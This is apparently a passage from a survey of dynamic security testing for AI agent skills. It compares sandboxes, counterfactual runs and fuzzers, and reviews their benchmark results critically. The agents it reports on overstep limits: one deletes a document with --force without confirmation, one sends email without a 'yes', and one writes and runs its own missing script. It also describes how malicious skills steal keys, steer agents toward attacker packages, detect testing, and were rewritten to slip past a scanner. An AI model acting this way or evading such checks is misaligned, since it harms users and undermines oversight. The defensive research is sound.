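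Ji and colleagues argue that none of this is a flaw in the detector, which reliably judges whatever the agent does. But that is little help to someone deciding whether to install a skill, because their own agent may run a different model, or they may ask for something that makes the optional download look necessary. A clean result applies only to one skill, run by one agent and model in one session.

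Agents also ignore harmless skills. Bühler and colleagues had an agent attempt 77 tasks, three times each, with skills available. Among the tasks where all three attempts succeeded, the agent reached the result without the skill's guidance in 17% of cases. A tester who checks only that the task succeeded could therefore approve a skill the agent barely used.

In 18% of cases, the agent did things unrelated to the task. A sandbox may therefore record suspicious behaviour that the skill didn't cause. Control runs without the skill can help to distinguish this behaviour from what the skill does cause.

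AgentSpy, the monitoring system that Bühler and colleagues built, gives the agent a real task and a complete virtual machine, whereas SkillDetonate shows it little beyond the skill's own files. AgentSpy checks system calls against fixed rules and raises an alarm if even one is forbidden. Its general rules flagged four of five attack categories and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. A fuller environment might avoid some of the misses caused by absent files, but the two evaluations used different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

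Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to carry out every instruction in a skill, however suspicious, much as analysts of ordinary malware force a program down branches it would not normally take. Such an agent would address the largest cause of misses, but Ji and colleagues present it as future work. They also expect some skills to detect when they are being tested, including some that persuade the agent to skip the harmful part during a test.

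Another remedy is to treat a clean run as inconclusive, whereas SkillDetonate returns either "malicious" or "safe". *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a system that takes a suspicious finding from static analysis and tries to reproduce it in a sandbox. Recorded events and fixed rules can confirm the finding, but a failure to reproduce it does not count as evidence that the skill is harmless. This approach is safer because agents often skip instructions, so a harmful skill can produce a clean run.

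### A sandbox that records harmful steps without performing them

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) handle an agent's reluctance to run a skill by telling it to try the skill safely, with harmless dummy files, and to skip anything dangerous. Whenever the agent skips a step, it records the command and the reason. These records allow a refusal to be used as evidence, whereas a refusal would leave SkillDetonate with nothing to judge.

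The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, gets one session of up to 300 seconds per skill. The sandbox records system calls and network traffic during the session, and compares the files on disk before and after.

The agent's notes need careful handling. If it writes that it refused to send credentials, nobody has yet shown that the skill asked it to. The analysis therefore looks for the matching instruction in the skill's own files. It gives each suspicious pattern a base score of 40, 70 or 100 for severity, then multiplies that by a factor for the quality of the evidence:

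| Evidence | Factor | Limit on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related remarks with no clear source in the skill | 0.45 | at most 25 |
| Harmful intent traced to a particular line, command or file | 0.70 | none |
| A dangerous step found in the skill, which the agent skipped | 0.85 | at least 85 |
| Behaviour observed during the run | 1.00 | none |
| Observed behaviour that several records confirm | 1.15 | none |

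The strongest pattern counts in full and the others at a tenth of their value:

total = min(100, strongest score + 0.1 × sum of the other scores + bonus)

The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on the number of independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a skill has a medium-severity pattern that the analysis has traced to its instructions (70 × 0.70 = 49) and a low-severity one that the sandbox observed (40 × 1.00 = 40). Its total before any bonus is 49 + 4 = 53. The threshold for a malicious score is 35, so a single dangerous step that the agent skipped, which scores at least 85, is enough to exceed it. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test how much their results depend on these numbers.

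A group of language models makes the final decision about whether a skill is malicious, using the score, the skill's files, the matches from a static scan, and a lookup of known threats. To find out what each source of evidence adds, the team tested the group with different combinations of evidence on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

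| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Files and static matches | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Files and sandbox records | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Files, static matches and sandbox records | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Adding the static matches alone cut recall from 68% to 35%, perhaps because the models treated a lack of serious matches as evidence that a skill was safe. When the models also had the sandbox records, the static matches helped them catch five more malicious skills.

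The sandbox records clearly help, but some of the rise from 0.70 to 0.85 may come from adding a second, possibly better, reader rather than from running the skill. The records include notes from Opus 4.8, which had read the skill after being told to look for unsafe instructions. The verdicts came from versions of Qwen, the largest with 122 billion parameters. A comparison in which Opus 4.8 only read the files would have helped to settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

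A skill called research-lookup received a final verdict of "malware", with a score of 92, because the models misjudged evidence that was sufficient to clear it. Its setup guide tells the user to download a company's installer and run it immediately, and its script sends an access key to the service that the key is for. The sandbox correctly scored the skill below the threshold, at 27.5, and one of the models' own findings described the installation command as harmless.

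The false-positive rate, about 8%, is higher than SkillDetonate's 2%, but the harmless skills may have been harder to classify. Cisco's scanner, run without its language model, flagged 33 of these 60 skills (55%), compared with 2% of the undisguised harmless skills in the study by Ji and colleagues. Part of that gap could come from how each team turned the scanner's alerts into a verdict, since Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if it raised a single alert of any severity.

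Some of the 60 "harmless" skills came from a public list, and the team did not check these independently. The team also ran each skill only once and did not test attackers who adapt to the system. An attacker who knows that skipped steps count as evidence has a reason to make the harmful step look too ordinary to skip.

### SandyClaw and skills that recommend packages

Permiso Security launched a commercial sandbox, SandyClaw, on 2 April 2026 and called it the first of its kind for agent skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues had already run thousands of skills in a research sandbox, so SandyClaw could be the first only among commercial products.

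According to Permiso Security's *Introducing SandyClaw*, a customer uploads a skill, chooses a model and supplies a test request. A live agent then runs the skill while SandyClaw records the model's actions, network connections, file access and attempts to read the machine's settings. SandyClaw also decrypts outgoing traffic, which could reveal a hidden email recipient that a list of network connections would not show. It then checks the record for known signs of attack, using four existing detection tools and Permiso's own rules.

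The company says that it observes everything a skill does and rates its product's resistance to evasion as "high", but it gives no error rates. Even a perfect recording covers only what the skill did in response to the customer's test request.

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide an independent test in *Trust Me, Import This*. They studied skills that steer a coding agent towards a software package (a published piece of reusable code) that an attacker has chosen. The user gets the ordinary code they asked for, but it relies on that package. This is a difficult case for a sandbox because nothing harmful has to happen until somebody installs the package.

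SandyClaw flagged all five test skills, each built for a different model. Two of three static scanners missed all five, and the third rated them low risk. Of four tools based on language models or agents, one caught all five and the other three caught none.

Liu, Hsu and colleagues caution that SandyClaw also uses a language model (GPT-4.1 in their tests), which may have contributed to its success. The model could have recognised the odd recommendation by reading the skill, without the sandbox. The five skills also used the same method to promote the same package, so they are closer to one case than to five. The comparison included no harmless skills, so it did not test whether legitimate skills, many of which also recommend packages, would cause false alarms.

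The researchers then revised one skill using SandyClaw's reports on why it had flagged the skill. SandyClaw's verdict dropped from "malicious" to "suspicious", and its assessment of the run itself became "benign", but the revised skill still steered the agent to the chosen package in 65.5% of test requests. This result comes from a single skill tested on one fairly small model.

### Which behaviours leave a trace

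Ji and colleagues selected skills whose harm shows up in system calls, so SkillDetonate's 87.3% result applies only to that kind of harm. For skills that attack through instructions to the model, *MalSkillBench* relies on the agent's reply rather than system calls, using a language model to judge whether the attack worked, the agent refused it, or it had no effect.

Even credential theft can be partly invisible to a monitor that watches system calls. Programs usually receive environment variables when they start and keep them in memory, where a script can read a secret key without making a system call. SkillDetonate's confidentiality rule starts from sensitive files, and Ji and colleagues don't explain how it would treat a key that was never in such a file. In the Liu survey, collecting keys and tokens from environment variables was far more common than opening password files. Adding a decoy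 key to the environment variables would help if the tester can recognise it in outgoing traffic.

For many behaviours the trace exists but looks the same as ordinary work, so the tester needs something else to tell them apart.

| Behaviour | Trace from a run | What helps to tell it from ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a password or key file | A file read, then an outgoing connection | Taint tracking and a list of approved addresses |
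| Taking keys from the machine's settings | Often none for the read; a connection when the key leaves | A decoy key that turns up in decrypted traffic |
| Downloading and running outside code | A connection, a new file and a new process | A list of trusted sources |
| Changing or deleting the user's files | Writes or deletions outside permitted folders | What the user asked for |
| Staying active after the task | Changes to startup files or scheduled jobs | Whether the advertised task needs them |
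| Mining cryptocurrency | A long-running process with heavy processor use | Whether the advertised task needs it |
| Adding a hidden email recipient | A connection to the usual mail service | The decrypted message, compared with the request |
| Steering an agent to a chosen package | A line of code or an installation command | Knowledge of the package, and a comparison without the skill |
| Overriding the agent's rules | Often only a change in its replies | A judgement of the text |
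| Wasting paid model usage | Extra calls to the model | The task's normal cost |
| Favouring one seller's products | None that stands out in a single run | Many runs with and without the skill |
| Harm whose trigger never arose | None | Another run in which the trigger arises |

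## Experiments that compare runs with and without the skill

A sandbox log mixes actions a skill caused with actions the agent would have taken anyway. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran nearly all of 6,309 marketplace skills in a sandbox and, for a smaller group, added a control run without the skill. The agent used the shell and read environment variables in every control run, so neither action is evidence against a loaded skill.

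*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that tests skills through controlled experiments. The tool gives an agent the same task with and without the skill, isolates the differences between the two runs, and checks whether the advertised task required them. If it didn't, Li and colleagues call the result "capability drift".

### From a suspicious passage to a test plan

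SkillSentry first infers a capability contract from the skill's description, the user's inputs and the deployer's policy. The contract lists the resources, operations, targets and output that the task requires. For the invented report formatter, it would cover reading the chosen report, downloading a template and saving the result. The contract includes a permission requested by the skill's author only if the task needs it.

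The Pandey survey, like Unit 42's, suggests that skill authors' declarations would make a poor contract. Of its 6,061 skills with readable metadata, only 770 listed any approved tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do.

A model has to decide what the contract allows, and there may be no single right answer. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another, so it defines excess relative to the user's request. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of excessive access, notes that an agent can often meet a request either with narrow access or through a broad shortcut. For example, a formatter could open a report by name or list the whole folder to find it, and a reasonable contract might allow either.

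Next, SkillSentry reads the skill's files and turns each passage that might exceed the contract into a test plan. A plan contains:

- a possible trigger
- the action that should follow
- the reason why the action may exceed the contract
- what the tester would observe if the action completed

Every part of a plan must cite something in the skill's files. A model acting as "semantic critic" checks the citations and discards plans that the files don't support. It doesn't decide whether the skill is safe. For the formatter, a plan might cite the lines that search the home folder and predict that the script will upload any login key it finds.

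### Two worlds and four runs

The formatter can steal a key only if the computer has one, so SkillSentry builds two simulated environments. The ordinary world contains only what the task needs. The decoy world, or "honey world" in the paper, starts in the same state but adds the smallest extra resource that the test plan requires, such as a fake key file with a unique mark. If a run shows that the script checks for something else first, the next test adds that too, provided the skill's files also support it.

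The agent then performs the task four times, with and without the skill in each world. Li and colleagues describe the comparison in words, but it is easy to write with sets. Let E(w, s) be the set of completed effects in world w, which is O (ordinary) or D (decoy), with s = 1 if the skill is on and s = 0 if it is off. The effects that the skill caused in world w are

K(w) = E(w, 1) ∖ E(w, 0)

where ∖ removes from the first set everything that also appears in the second. Two effects match only if they have the same action, target, outcome and final state. K(D) ∖ K(O) then contains whatever the decoy brought out. If C is the set of effects that the contract allows, the possible violations are

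(K(O) ∪ K(D)) ∖ C

One of the paper's cases is Oura Briefing, a skill with a cleanup helper. According to its documentation, the helper deletes temporary files only after the user confirms. The script actually deletes everything in a temporary folder and a cache without checking for confirmation. A model using Skill Vetter, a set of instructions for reading a skill's files, accepted the documentation and rated the skill normal.

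SkillSentry put decoy files in the cleanup folder and ran the task without confirming any deletion. Counting only what happened in that folder:

- E(D, 0) = {}, because the files stayed untouched without the skill.
- E(D, 1) = {two decoy files opened, files deleted without confirmation}.
- K(D) is therefore the same as E(D, 1).

The unconfirmed deletion is outside C because the skill's author had promised that it would ask before deleting. SkillSentry repeated the test, got the same result and marked the skill malicious. The same command would have had nothing to delete in an ordinary test environment with an empty folder.

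"Malicious" seems too strong here. Nobody profits when a skill deletes its own temporary files, and the missing check looks more like a bug, as in the smart-home skill that unlocked the door. If the author had promised nothing, the deletion might even have been within the contract.

Two runs can also differ by chance. Bühler and colleagues found that agents sometimes do things unrelated to the task, and a single control run can rule out only the unrelated actions that occur in it. SkillSentry reduces this risk by attributing an effect to the skill only if a passage in the skill explains it.

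### Why "unresolved" is not "safe"

The subtraction shows that the skill caused an effect, but not that the effect was harmful. Almost any skill with a script makes the agent run a command it wouldn't otherwise have run. A "dynamic verifier" therefore checks each remaining effect for evidence that it completed, such as a tool's result or a changed file. Neither a failed command nor the agent's own account counts as evidence. This check is stricter than the system built by Truong-Le and colleagues, which counts a dangerous step as evidence even if the agent skipped it.

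A reviewer also checks whether the advertised task needed the effect. This should prevent false alarms like one described in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026). A scanner blocked a phone-call skill called clawcall for sending its access key to the service that issued the key, which is ordinary authentication. In the paper's analysis of six scanners, 36% of the findings that led to false alarms concerned access to credentials or local settings.

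SkillSentry gives one of three verdicts. A skill is "unsafe" if it caused at least one completed effect that has support in the skill's files and falls outside the contract. It gets "no verified violation" only if all the required tests finished without such an effect. If SkillSentry could not test some required behaviour, the verdict is "unresolved".

If a formatter steals keys only on one company's computers, and the simulation never satisfies the formatter's check for those computers, the formatter would be classed as unresolved, not safe. *SkillHarm*, a benchmark of attacks through skills, found that many apparent attack failures happened because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file, not because it resisted the attack.

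Li and colleagues don't explain how they score unresolved cases, which affects both recall and the false-positive rate. Suppose that 10 of 100 harmful skills are unresolved and SkillSentry flags 85 of the other 90. Recall is 85% if the unresolved skills count as misses, 94% if the researchers leave them out, and 95% if they count as flagged. Yang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their tests by reporting the number of failed runs for each scanner and stating that the rates exclude those runs.

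### Results on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven configurations of three existing scanners. Skill Vetter was the strongest competitor overall, and the table shows it running under the OpenClaw agent.

| Benchmark | Measure | SkillSentry | Skill Vetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulSkillBench | Recall | 99.50% | 89.00% |
| SkillTrustBench | Recall | 96.12% | 97.52% |
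| | False-positive rate | 4.15% | 49.48% |
| | F1 | 96.08% | 89.27% |
| MalSkillBench | Recall | 94.74% | 98.73% |
| | False-positive rate | 2.33% | 3.88% |
| | F1 | 96.43% | 97.44% |

SkillSentry's clearest advantage was on SkillTrustBench, where it flagged far fewer harmless skills. On MalSkillBench, Skill Vetter had a slightly higher F1 than SkillSentry without running anything.

SkillSentry's sample in that comparison was probably small. The smallest numbers that fit its percentages on MalSkillBench are 54 of 57 harmful skills caught and 1 of 43 harmless skills flagged. Skill Vetter's percentages fit the full benchmark of 3,944 harmful and 4,000 harmless skills. If SkillSentry ran on only 100 skills, a one-point difference in F1 means little, and one false alarm among 43 harmless skills is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12%.

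The samples seem to differ on SkillTrustBench as well. Judging by the percentages, SkillSentry was tested on about as many harmful as harmless skills, while the other scanners were tested on more than twice as many harmful skills as harmless ones. That difference would, if anything, lower SkillSentry's F1 a little, but there is no way to tell whether its skills were easier to classify.

The 99.5% on HarmfulSkillBench (199 of 200 skills) is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark contains no harmless skills, so a scanner that flagged everything would score 100%. Its publisher, TrustAIRLab, built it for a different purpose, to test whether models refuse skills that describe potentially harmful capabilities. A skill that openly offers something harmful does what it advertises, so it shouldn't count as capability drift.

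One of these 200 skills, EmotionWise, sends text to an online service that scores its emotional tone. SkillSentry accepted the request to that service but flagged the skill because the agent also read local files and credentials and ran two commands, none of which happened in the control run. The case study doesn't identify the credentials. A skill that uses an online service often has to read an access key for it, so reading the credentials could be theft or routine authentication.

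Other scanners that only read files have also scored well. On Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, Tencent's own scanner reached an F1 of 98.5% with a DeepSeek model, on a fixed subset of 556 cases. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Skill Vetter's F1 was between 88% and 94%, depending on the model, and its false-positive rate ranged from 6% to 31%. These results come from different collections of skills, so they can't be used to rank the tools against SkillSentry, but they suggest that reading files is a competitive method for undisguised skills.

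SkillSentry had a larger lead on disguised skills. Li and colleagues used four kinds of disguise, which rewrite the instructions, rearrange the code or move the harmful part without removing it. SkillSentry's F1 averaged about 93% across them, compared with 80% for the best other scanner on each disguise. Skill Vetter caught fewer than a quarter of the harmful skills under every disguise. SkillDetonate also helped most when attackers were trying to hide.

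In another experiment, the researchers inserted harmful capabilities into harmless skills. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which used both rules and a language model in this test, had a higher average F1 than SkillSentry (89.6% against 86.3%), but it flagged 29% of the harmless skills, compared with SkillSentry's 4%. Promptfoo's catalogue entry, *Dynamic Security Testing for Third-Party Agent Skills*, records no independent reproduction of SkillSentry's results.

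### How little unguided runs find

Li and colleagues also tested versions of SkillSentry with parts missing. When it ran skills without first reading their files for suspicious passages, it caught 2% of the harmful skills on HarmfulSkillBench, 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench. The researchers attribute this to the test tasks, which rarely meet the conditions that trigger hidden behaviour when they are written without guidance from those passages.

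According to the paper, only its cost measurements used a sample, but the percentages for most of these versions are also consistent with a sample. The smallest sample that fits has 50 harmful skills from HarmfulSkillBench, plus 25 harmful and 25 harmless skills from each of the other benchmarks. The 2%, 8% and 4% would then be one, two and one skills, respectively. The table adds up the counts implied by that sample.

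| Version of SkillSentry | Harmful skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the files but runs nothing | 80 of 100 | 4 of 50 |
| Runs skills without source guidance | 4 of 100 | 0 of 50 |
| Without the critic | 54 of 100 | 3 of 50 |
| Without decoys | 80 of 100 | 5 of 50 |
| Without control runs | 78 of 100 | 5 of 50 |
| Without the review for legitimate uses | 84 of 100 | 5 of 50 |

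The sample is small, but 4 of 100 is far below every other row, which is good evidence that SkillSentry's runs depend on guidance from the source.

Pandey and colleagues found a similar gap on a much larger scale. They ran each skill once, without targeting anything suspicious in its files. Half the skills contained evidence that they could use a shell, but only about one in twelve was seen using one. Running the skills raised a threat flag for 44 of them, and reading the files raised one for 303. Only 11 were flagged by both methods.

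Those flags are unconfirmed model scores, and the company that makes the scanner employs three of the five authors. Some skills that were flagged when read but not when run may be false alarms rather than attacks that the runs missed. The evidence about capabilities is more useful because it doesn't depend on deciding who is malicious, though a model inferred the capabilities too.

Unguided runs sometimes do better. SkillDetonate caught most of the real malicious skills in its test without such test plans, but it shows the agent little beyond the skill's own files, and the test covered only harm that its sandbox could reproduce. SkillSentry's 4% figure applies to generated tasks and a strict standard of proof.

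### Decoys, control runs and the verifier

Removing the decoys lowered SkillSentry's average F1 on the two mixed benchmarks from 96.3% to 85.5%. Removing the control runs raised its average false-positive rate from 3.2% to 10%, and removing the verifier raised it to 34%. Li and colleagues conclude that decoys provide coverage, control runs identify the cause of an effect, and the verifier prevents false alarms, which is plausible but only weakly supported by these results.

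The 34% is an average of 18% and 50%. The smallest samples that fit those figures are 11 and 2 harmless skills, in which case the 50% would be one false alarm in two skills. The paper doesn't explain why this version has fewer skills than most of the others, though unresolved or failed runs might have been excluded.

The rise to 10% is also hard to interpret. It is 5 false alarms in 50 skills, and the version without decoys and the version without the review for legitimate uses each produced the same number. Decoys and the review do different jobs, so the matching figures may reflect the sample more than what Li and colleagues removed.

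Recall on SkillTrustBench is stronger evidence that the complete version was tested under different conditions. It was 96% with the review for legitimate uses and 76% without it. The review can withdraw a finding but can't create one, so removing it should never reduce the number of harmful skills caught. Either the smaller sample was harder, or results vary a great deal between runs.

The comparison also can't show how many more harmful skills SkillSentry catches by running them. The version that only read the files caught 80 of 100, about as many as the versions without decoys or control runs. Testing the complete version on the same 100 harmful and 50 harmless skills would show what the runs add.

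### When one model writes the test and judges it

SkillSentry uses a language model to generate tests and another, or the same one, to judge the evidence. Li and colleagues tried different pairings of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao on three benchmarks. The average score, measured as recall on HarmfulSkillBench and F1 on the other two, was 93.57% when the same model did both jobs and 73.89% for mixed pairs. In 10 of the 12 combinations of generator and benchmark, the best judge was the generator itself.

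They attribute this to the contract. If the generator's contract lets a formatter read only the chosen report, but the judge's lets it read the whole folder, the judge will dismiss the evidence the generator produced. A stronger judge can't fix this mismatch or recover evidence the generator never obtained.

A less reassuring possibility is that a model tends to confirm suspicions it generated itself. This bias would raise the score on HarmfulSkillBench, which has no harmless skills, but on the other two benchmarks it would also cause false alarms and lower precision, so it can't easily explain the whole gap.

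Using one model in both roles weakens security in a way that these averages may not show. If an attacker's description persuades the model that a formatter needs login keys, the model is likely to make the same mistake when it judges the run. The critic and the verifier can also share a model, although they receive different prompts and evidence. Even with the same model in both roles, SkillSentry's F1 on SkillTrustBench ranged from 82% to 96% depending on which model was used.

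### Measuring cost with the same comparison

Researchers also use paired runs to test whether a skill helps an agent. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes a system that grades an agent with and without a skill, which reveals skills that make the agent perform worse. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) also records an "efficiency regression" when both runs succeed but the one with the skill uses far more tokens or time.

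Comparing runs with and without the skill could help detect token draining, since the run without it gives an estimate of the task's normal token use. But high token use isn't proof of abuse. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports on a skill for automated builds on GitLab that used 22 times as many tokens and raised the success rate by 14.3 percentage points. The design in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* also allows a comparison with another skill for the same job, which would be a fairer test of whether the token use is excessive.

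Biased advice would take many such pairs to detect, because an agent may recommend different products in two runs by chance.

### What a test plan can't anticipate

SkillSentry discards any test plan that the skill's files don't support, so it can miss harmful content outside those files. The financial adviser skill money-radar, for example, fetched its product list from the publisher's server. SkillSentry could plan a test around the instruction to fetch the list, but its simulated server would return an invented list, and the publisher could change the real one later.

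Outside packages cause a similar problem. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declared dependencies, and 2,830 of them did not fix the version of at least one dependency. Someone who gains control of such a package can add harmful code without changing the skill that SkillSentry tested.

Sandboxed runs can miss scripts that nothing else in the skill refers to. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, but no other file mentioned the script, so their sandbox never ran it. SkillSentry might do better because its plans start from the files. In one case it ran an optional setup script from Mission Control, which its author advertised as a read-only monitoring dashboard, and the script made a shared log folder writable by every user of the computer. Such a test shows what the script does, but not how likely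 a user's agent is to run it.

The contract also has a weakness, because it relies on the description written by the skill's author. Authors can't widen the contract by requesting a permission the task doesn't need, but they can widen it by advertising a task that does need the permission. If the formatter's description offered to "back up your settings and login keys to our cloud", sending the keys to the author's server could fall within the contract. The deployment policy might still forbid this, but only if its writer thought to protect those keys.

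## Fuzzing skills with generated requests

SkillSentry reads a skill's files to decide what to test. A fuzzer can start with much less information, because it uses the result of each attempt to choose the next one.

Fuzzers for ordinary programs, like the one for the image viewer, are usually coverage-guided, meaning they build on inputs that reach new code. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) examines whether a language model could make this guidance unnecessary by writing good input generators. With or without coverage guidance, a fuzzer can often run a small program thousands of times a second.

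Little of this carries over to skills. An agent's own code mostly passes text to a model and carries out what comes back, so two very different requests may run the same code. *VeriGrey* (2026), which fuzzes agents with instructions hidden in the content they read, therefore records the sequence of tools the agent calls rather than which code runs. Agents also vary between runs, so an input that came close to a violation once may not do so again. Each attempt takes a full agent session, which limits a campaign to dozens of attempts rather than millions.

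Fuzzers usually detect bugs by watching for crashes, and this signal is the hardest part of fuzzing to replace when a skill can misbehave without crashing. SEFZ, the fuzzer Li, Wen and colleagues used to find the smart-home skill that unlocks doors without confirmation, instead looks for violations of the safety rules in a skill's own SKILL.md.

### From a written rule to a forbidden path

Coda is an online document service, and a Coda skill on ClawHub lets an agent manage a user's documents. SEFZ found that the agent could delete a document without the confirmation that the skill requires:

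1. The skill's rules require explicit confirmation "in interactive mode" before any deletion. They reserve the option `--force`, which skips the question, for automated scripts.
2. A model reads the rule and fills in a short form. The form records the action (deletion), its place in the forbidden path (the end) and the step that must come before it (confirmation).
3. Ordinary code matches the form to one of three templates. The result is a forbidden path from the user's request to a deletion, with no confirmation in between.
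4. A simulated user writes, "Delete my Doc B in Coda."
5. The agent decides that "interactive mode" doesn't apply to an autonomous agent, and runs the delete command with `--force`.
6. SEFZ searches its record of the run, finds the forbidden path and reports a violation.

The form limits the model to one narrow task whose result a person can inspect. If a model had instead written the forbidden path directly in step 2, a misreading would have distorted every later verdict.

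The record is a graph. Its events are uses of the skill, tool calls, files or services that the agent reaches, and requests for confirmation. Its links show which event started another, passed data to it or came before it. Each event carries labels from a small set:

- *tainted*: handles data from the user or another outside source
- *sens*: handles sensitive data
- *ask*: asks the user for confirmation
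- *exec*: changes something
- *cred*: reads or sends a password or key

A forbidden path has three parts, (S, D, G): the labels at its start, the labels at its end, and the labels that would make it acceptable. If λ(e) is the set of labels on event e, a run breaks the rule when it contains a chain of linked events from a to b such that

S ⊆ λ(a), D ⊆ λ(b), and λ(e) ∩ G = ∅ for every event e between them.

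For the Coda rule, S is {tainted}, D is {exec_delete} (a narrower form of *exec*), and G is {ask}. The other two templates cover sensitive data that reaches an outside action and requests that reach passwords or keys.

This check needs no model and always gives the same answer for the same labelled record. But a model adds many of the labels, so a labelling mistake can still produce a wrong verdict. As a sensible precaution, SEFZ records confirmation requests where they occur instead of trusting the agent's claim to have asked.

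SEFZ runs each request three times and merges the records, so one bad run is enough to count as a violation. This makes sense for a lock that should never open without confirmation. But the merged record might also contain a path that no single run followed, which could cause false alarms.

### How SEFZ chooses the next request

SEFZ starts with tasks a real user might set. Some exercise one declared function, some come close to a rule, and others are broad, such as "Clean up my workspace." A model then rewrites one of the user's messages, using one of 16 operators in four families.

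| Family | What the new message tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation weakening | Whether a vague reply counts as a yes | "I suppose so, probably." |
| Precondition skipping | Whether urgency or claimed authority replaces a required step | "I'm the owner, just delete it." |
| Action reframing | Whether the rule still applies when the verb changes | "Take care of file X for me." |
| Resource redirection | Whether limits on addresses and amounts hold near their edges | "Transfer $99.99 to merchant." |

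Another model rejects rewrites that look like attempts to override the agent's instructions. The study calls the remaining requests benign, but that description is generous. One operator claims that a fire alarm is going off, and another cites a manager's approval that the agent can't check. By contrast, many people would accept "Whatever, just go ahead" as consent. The study doesn't report how many violations depended on messages like these.

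Most runs break no rule, so a simple yes-or-no result would give the fuzzer little to work with. SEFZ instead scores how close a run came to a forbidden path:

ρ = (m₁ + m₂ + m₃) / 3

Here m₁ is 1 if an event with the starting labels occurred, m₂ is 1 if one with the end labels occurred too, and m₃ is 1 if an unbroken forbidden path joined them. For the Coda rule, a run that only lists documents scores 1/3. Deleting one after asking scores 2/3, and deleting it without asking scores 1. The full reward is

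R = 0.7 × (highest ρ for any rule) + 0.3 × novelty

where novelty is the share of the run's combinations of events, links and labels that SEFZ has not seen before.

SEFZ uses these rewards to decide which kind of rewrite to try next, through a method called Thompson sampling. Suppose two operators have been tried a few times, and each result was simply a success or a failure. Operator A succeeded in 3 of 5 attempts and operator B in 1 of 6. Before any attempts, every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible for both, which is the distribution Beta(1, 1). Each success adds 1 to the first number and each failure adds 1 to the second:

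- A has Beta(1 + 3, 1 + 2) = Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 4/7, or about 0.57.
- B has Beta(1 + 1, 1 + 5) = Beta(2, 6), with a mean of 2/8, or 0.25.

The fuzzer draws a random value from each operator's distribution and uses the operator with the higher value. It picks A about 91% of the time, but still tries B occasionally in case B's early failures were bad luck.

SEFZ's rewards are graded, so it adds R to the first number and 1 − R to the second. If A's next request leads to a deletion after proper confirmation, and nothing in the record is new, R is 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.47. A's distribution becomes Beta(4.47, 3.53), with a mean of 0.56. In practice, SEFZ chooses a family of operators this way, then picks an operator from that family at random. It also adds a bonus of 50 for a first violation and 10 for a repeat. The study doesn't explain how those bonuses fit an update designed for rewards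 between 0 and 1.

### What SEFZ found in 402 skills

Li, Wen and colleagues ran SEFZ on 402 ClawHub skills and found violations in 120 (29.9%). They reported previously unknown, exploitable violations in 26 of the affected skills. Fuzzing took an average of 11 minutes per skill, and SEFZ stopped after 50 requests, or after 15 in a row without a new violation.

The 29.9% applies only to a filtered set of ClawHub skills. The team started with 13,433 skills and kept only those that stated explicit safety rules, could change something, handled sensitive resources and contained runnable code. A skill with no safety rules can't break any, so the filter removed many skills that may be just as dangerous.

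To find out which parts of SEFZ matter, the team removed them one at a time and tested each version on the same 50 skills.

| Version | Skills with a violation (of 50) | Requests before the first violation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SEFZ | 17 | 5 |
| Rewrites don't learn from earlier ones | 12 | 6.5 |
| Random choice of rule and operator | 11 | 9 |
| Fixed paraphrase templates instead of a model | 8 | 14 |

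The model's rewrites clearly help. It is less clear that learning from earlier rewrites does, because agents vary so much between runs that a difference of five skills could be partly chance. According to the introduction, the version used for this comparison lacks the closeness score, but according to the evaluation, it lacks only the memory of earlier rewrites. If the evaluation is right, no version isolates the effect of the closeness score.

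Simple paraphrases found almost half as many affected skills as the full system. Some rules evidently fail under plain requests, such as "Unlock the front door." A marketplace that can't afford a fuzzer might learn a lot by running a few ordinary requests several times each.

The team reviewed the violations by hand and identified six recurring faults in the rules:

- The rule depends on something that an agent doesn't have, such as a keyboard prompt.
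- It covers one dangerous command but not another. An SSH skill requires confirmation before adding a host, but not before removing one.
- It leaves words such as "confirm" or "sensitive" undefined.
- It relies on a missing file or tool. One security skill told the agent to run a script that wasn't included, so the agent wrote a script of its own and ran that.
- It appears after the instructions it should restrict. A cryptocurrency skill calls a command destructive in its security notes, but its quick-start guide runs the same command with confirmation turned off.
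- It conflicts with another part of the skill. A payment skill forbids collecting personal data, but its sign-up process requires a name, email address and phone number.

A careful reader could find the last two faults without running anything. Reading seems less reliable for other faults. Claude Opus 4.6 rated every rule for clarity and judged all the rules well written in 46 of the 120 affected skills. The study doesn't give this figure for the other 282 skills, so it is unclear whether the ratings predict violations.

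The false-positive rate is unknown because the team doesn't report how many alarms it checked and rejected. The team says that coarse labels, which can make a permitted action look forbidden, affected very few cases. Maintainers or the marketplace had confirmed three of the 26 exploitable cases when the paper was submitted. The other 23 may still have been waiting for a reply.

In one of the two detailed cases, a Google Workspace skill requires a "yes" before sending email. The agent showed a summary, the simulated user replied, "I'm not going to generate that content", and the agent sent the email anyway. The team treats the reply as an explicit refusal by the user, but it sounds more like the language model behind the simulated user refusing to write the next message. The agent was still wrong to send the email without a "yes", but the case is weaker evidence that agents ignore users who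 refuse.

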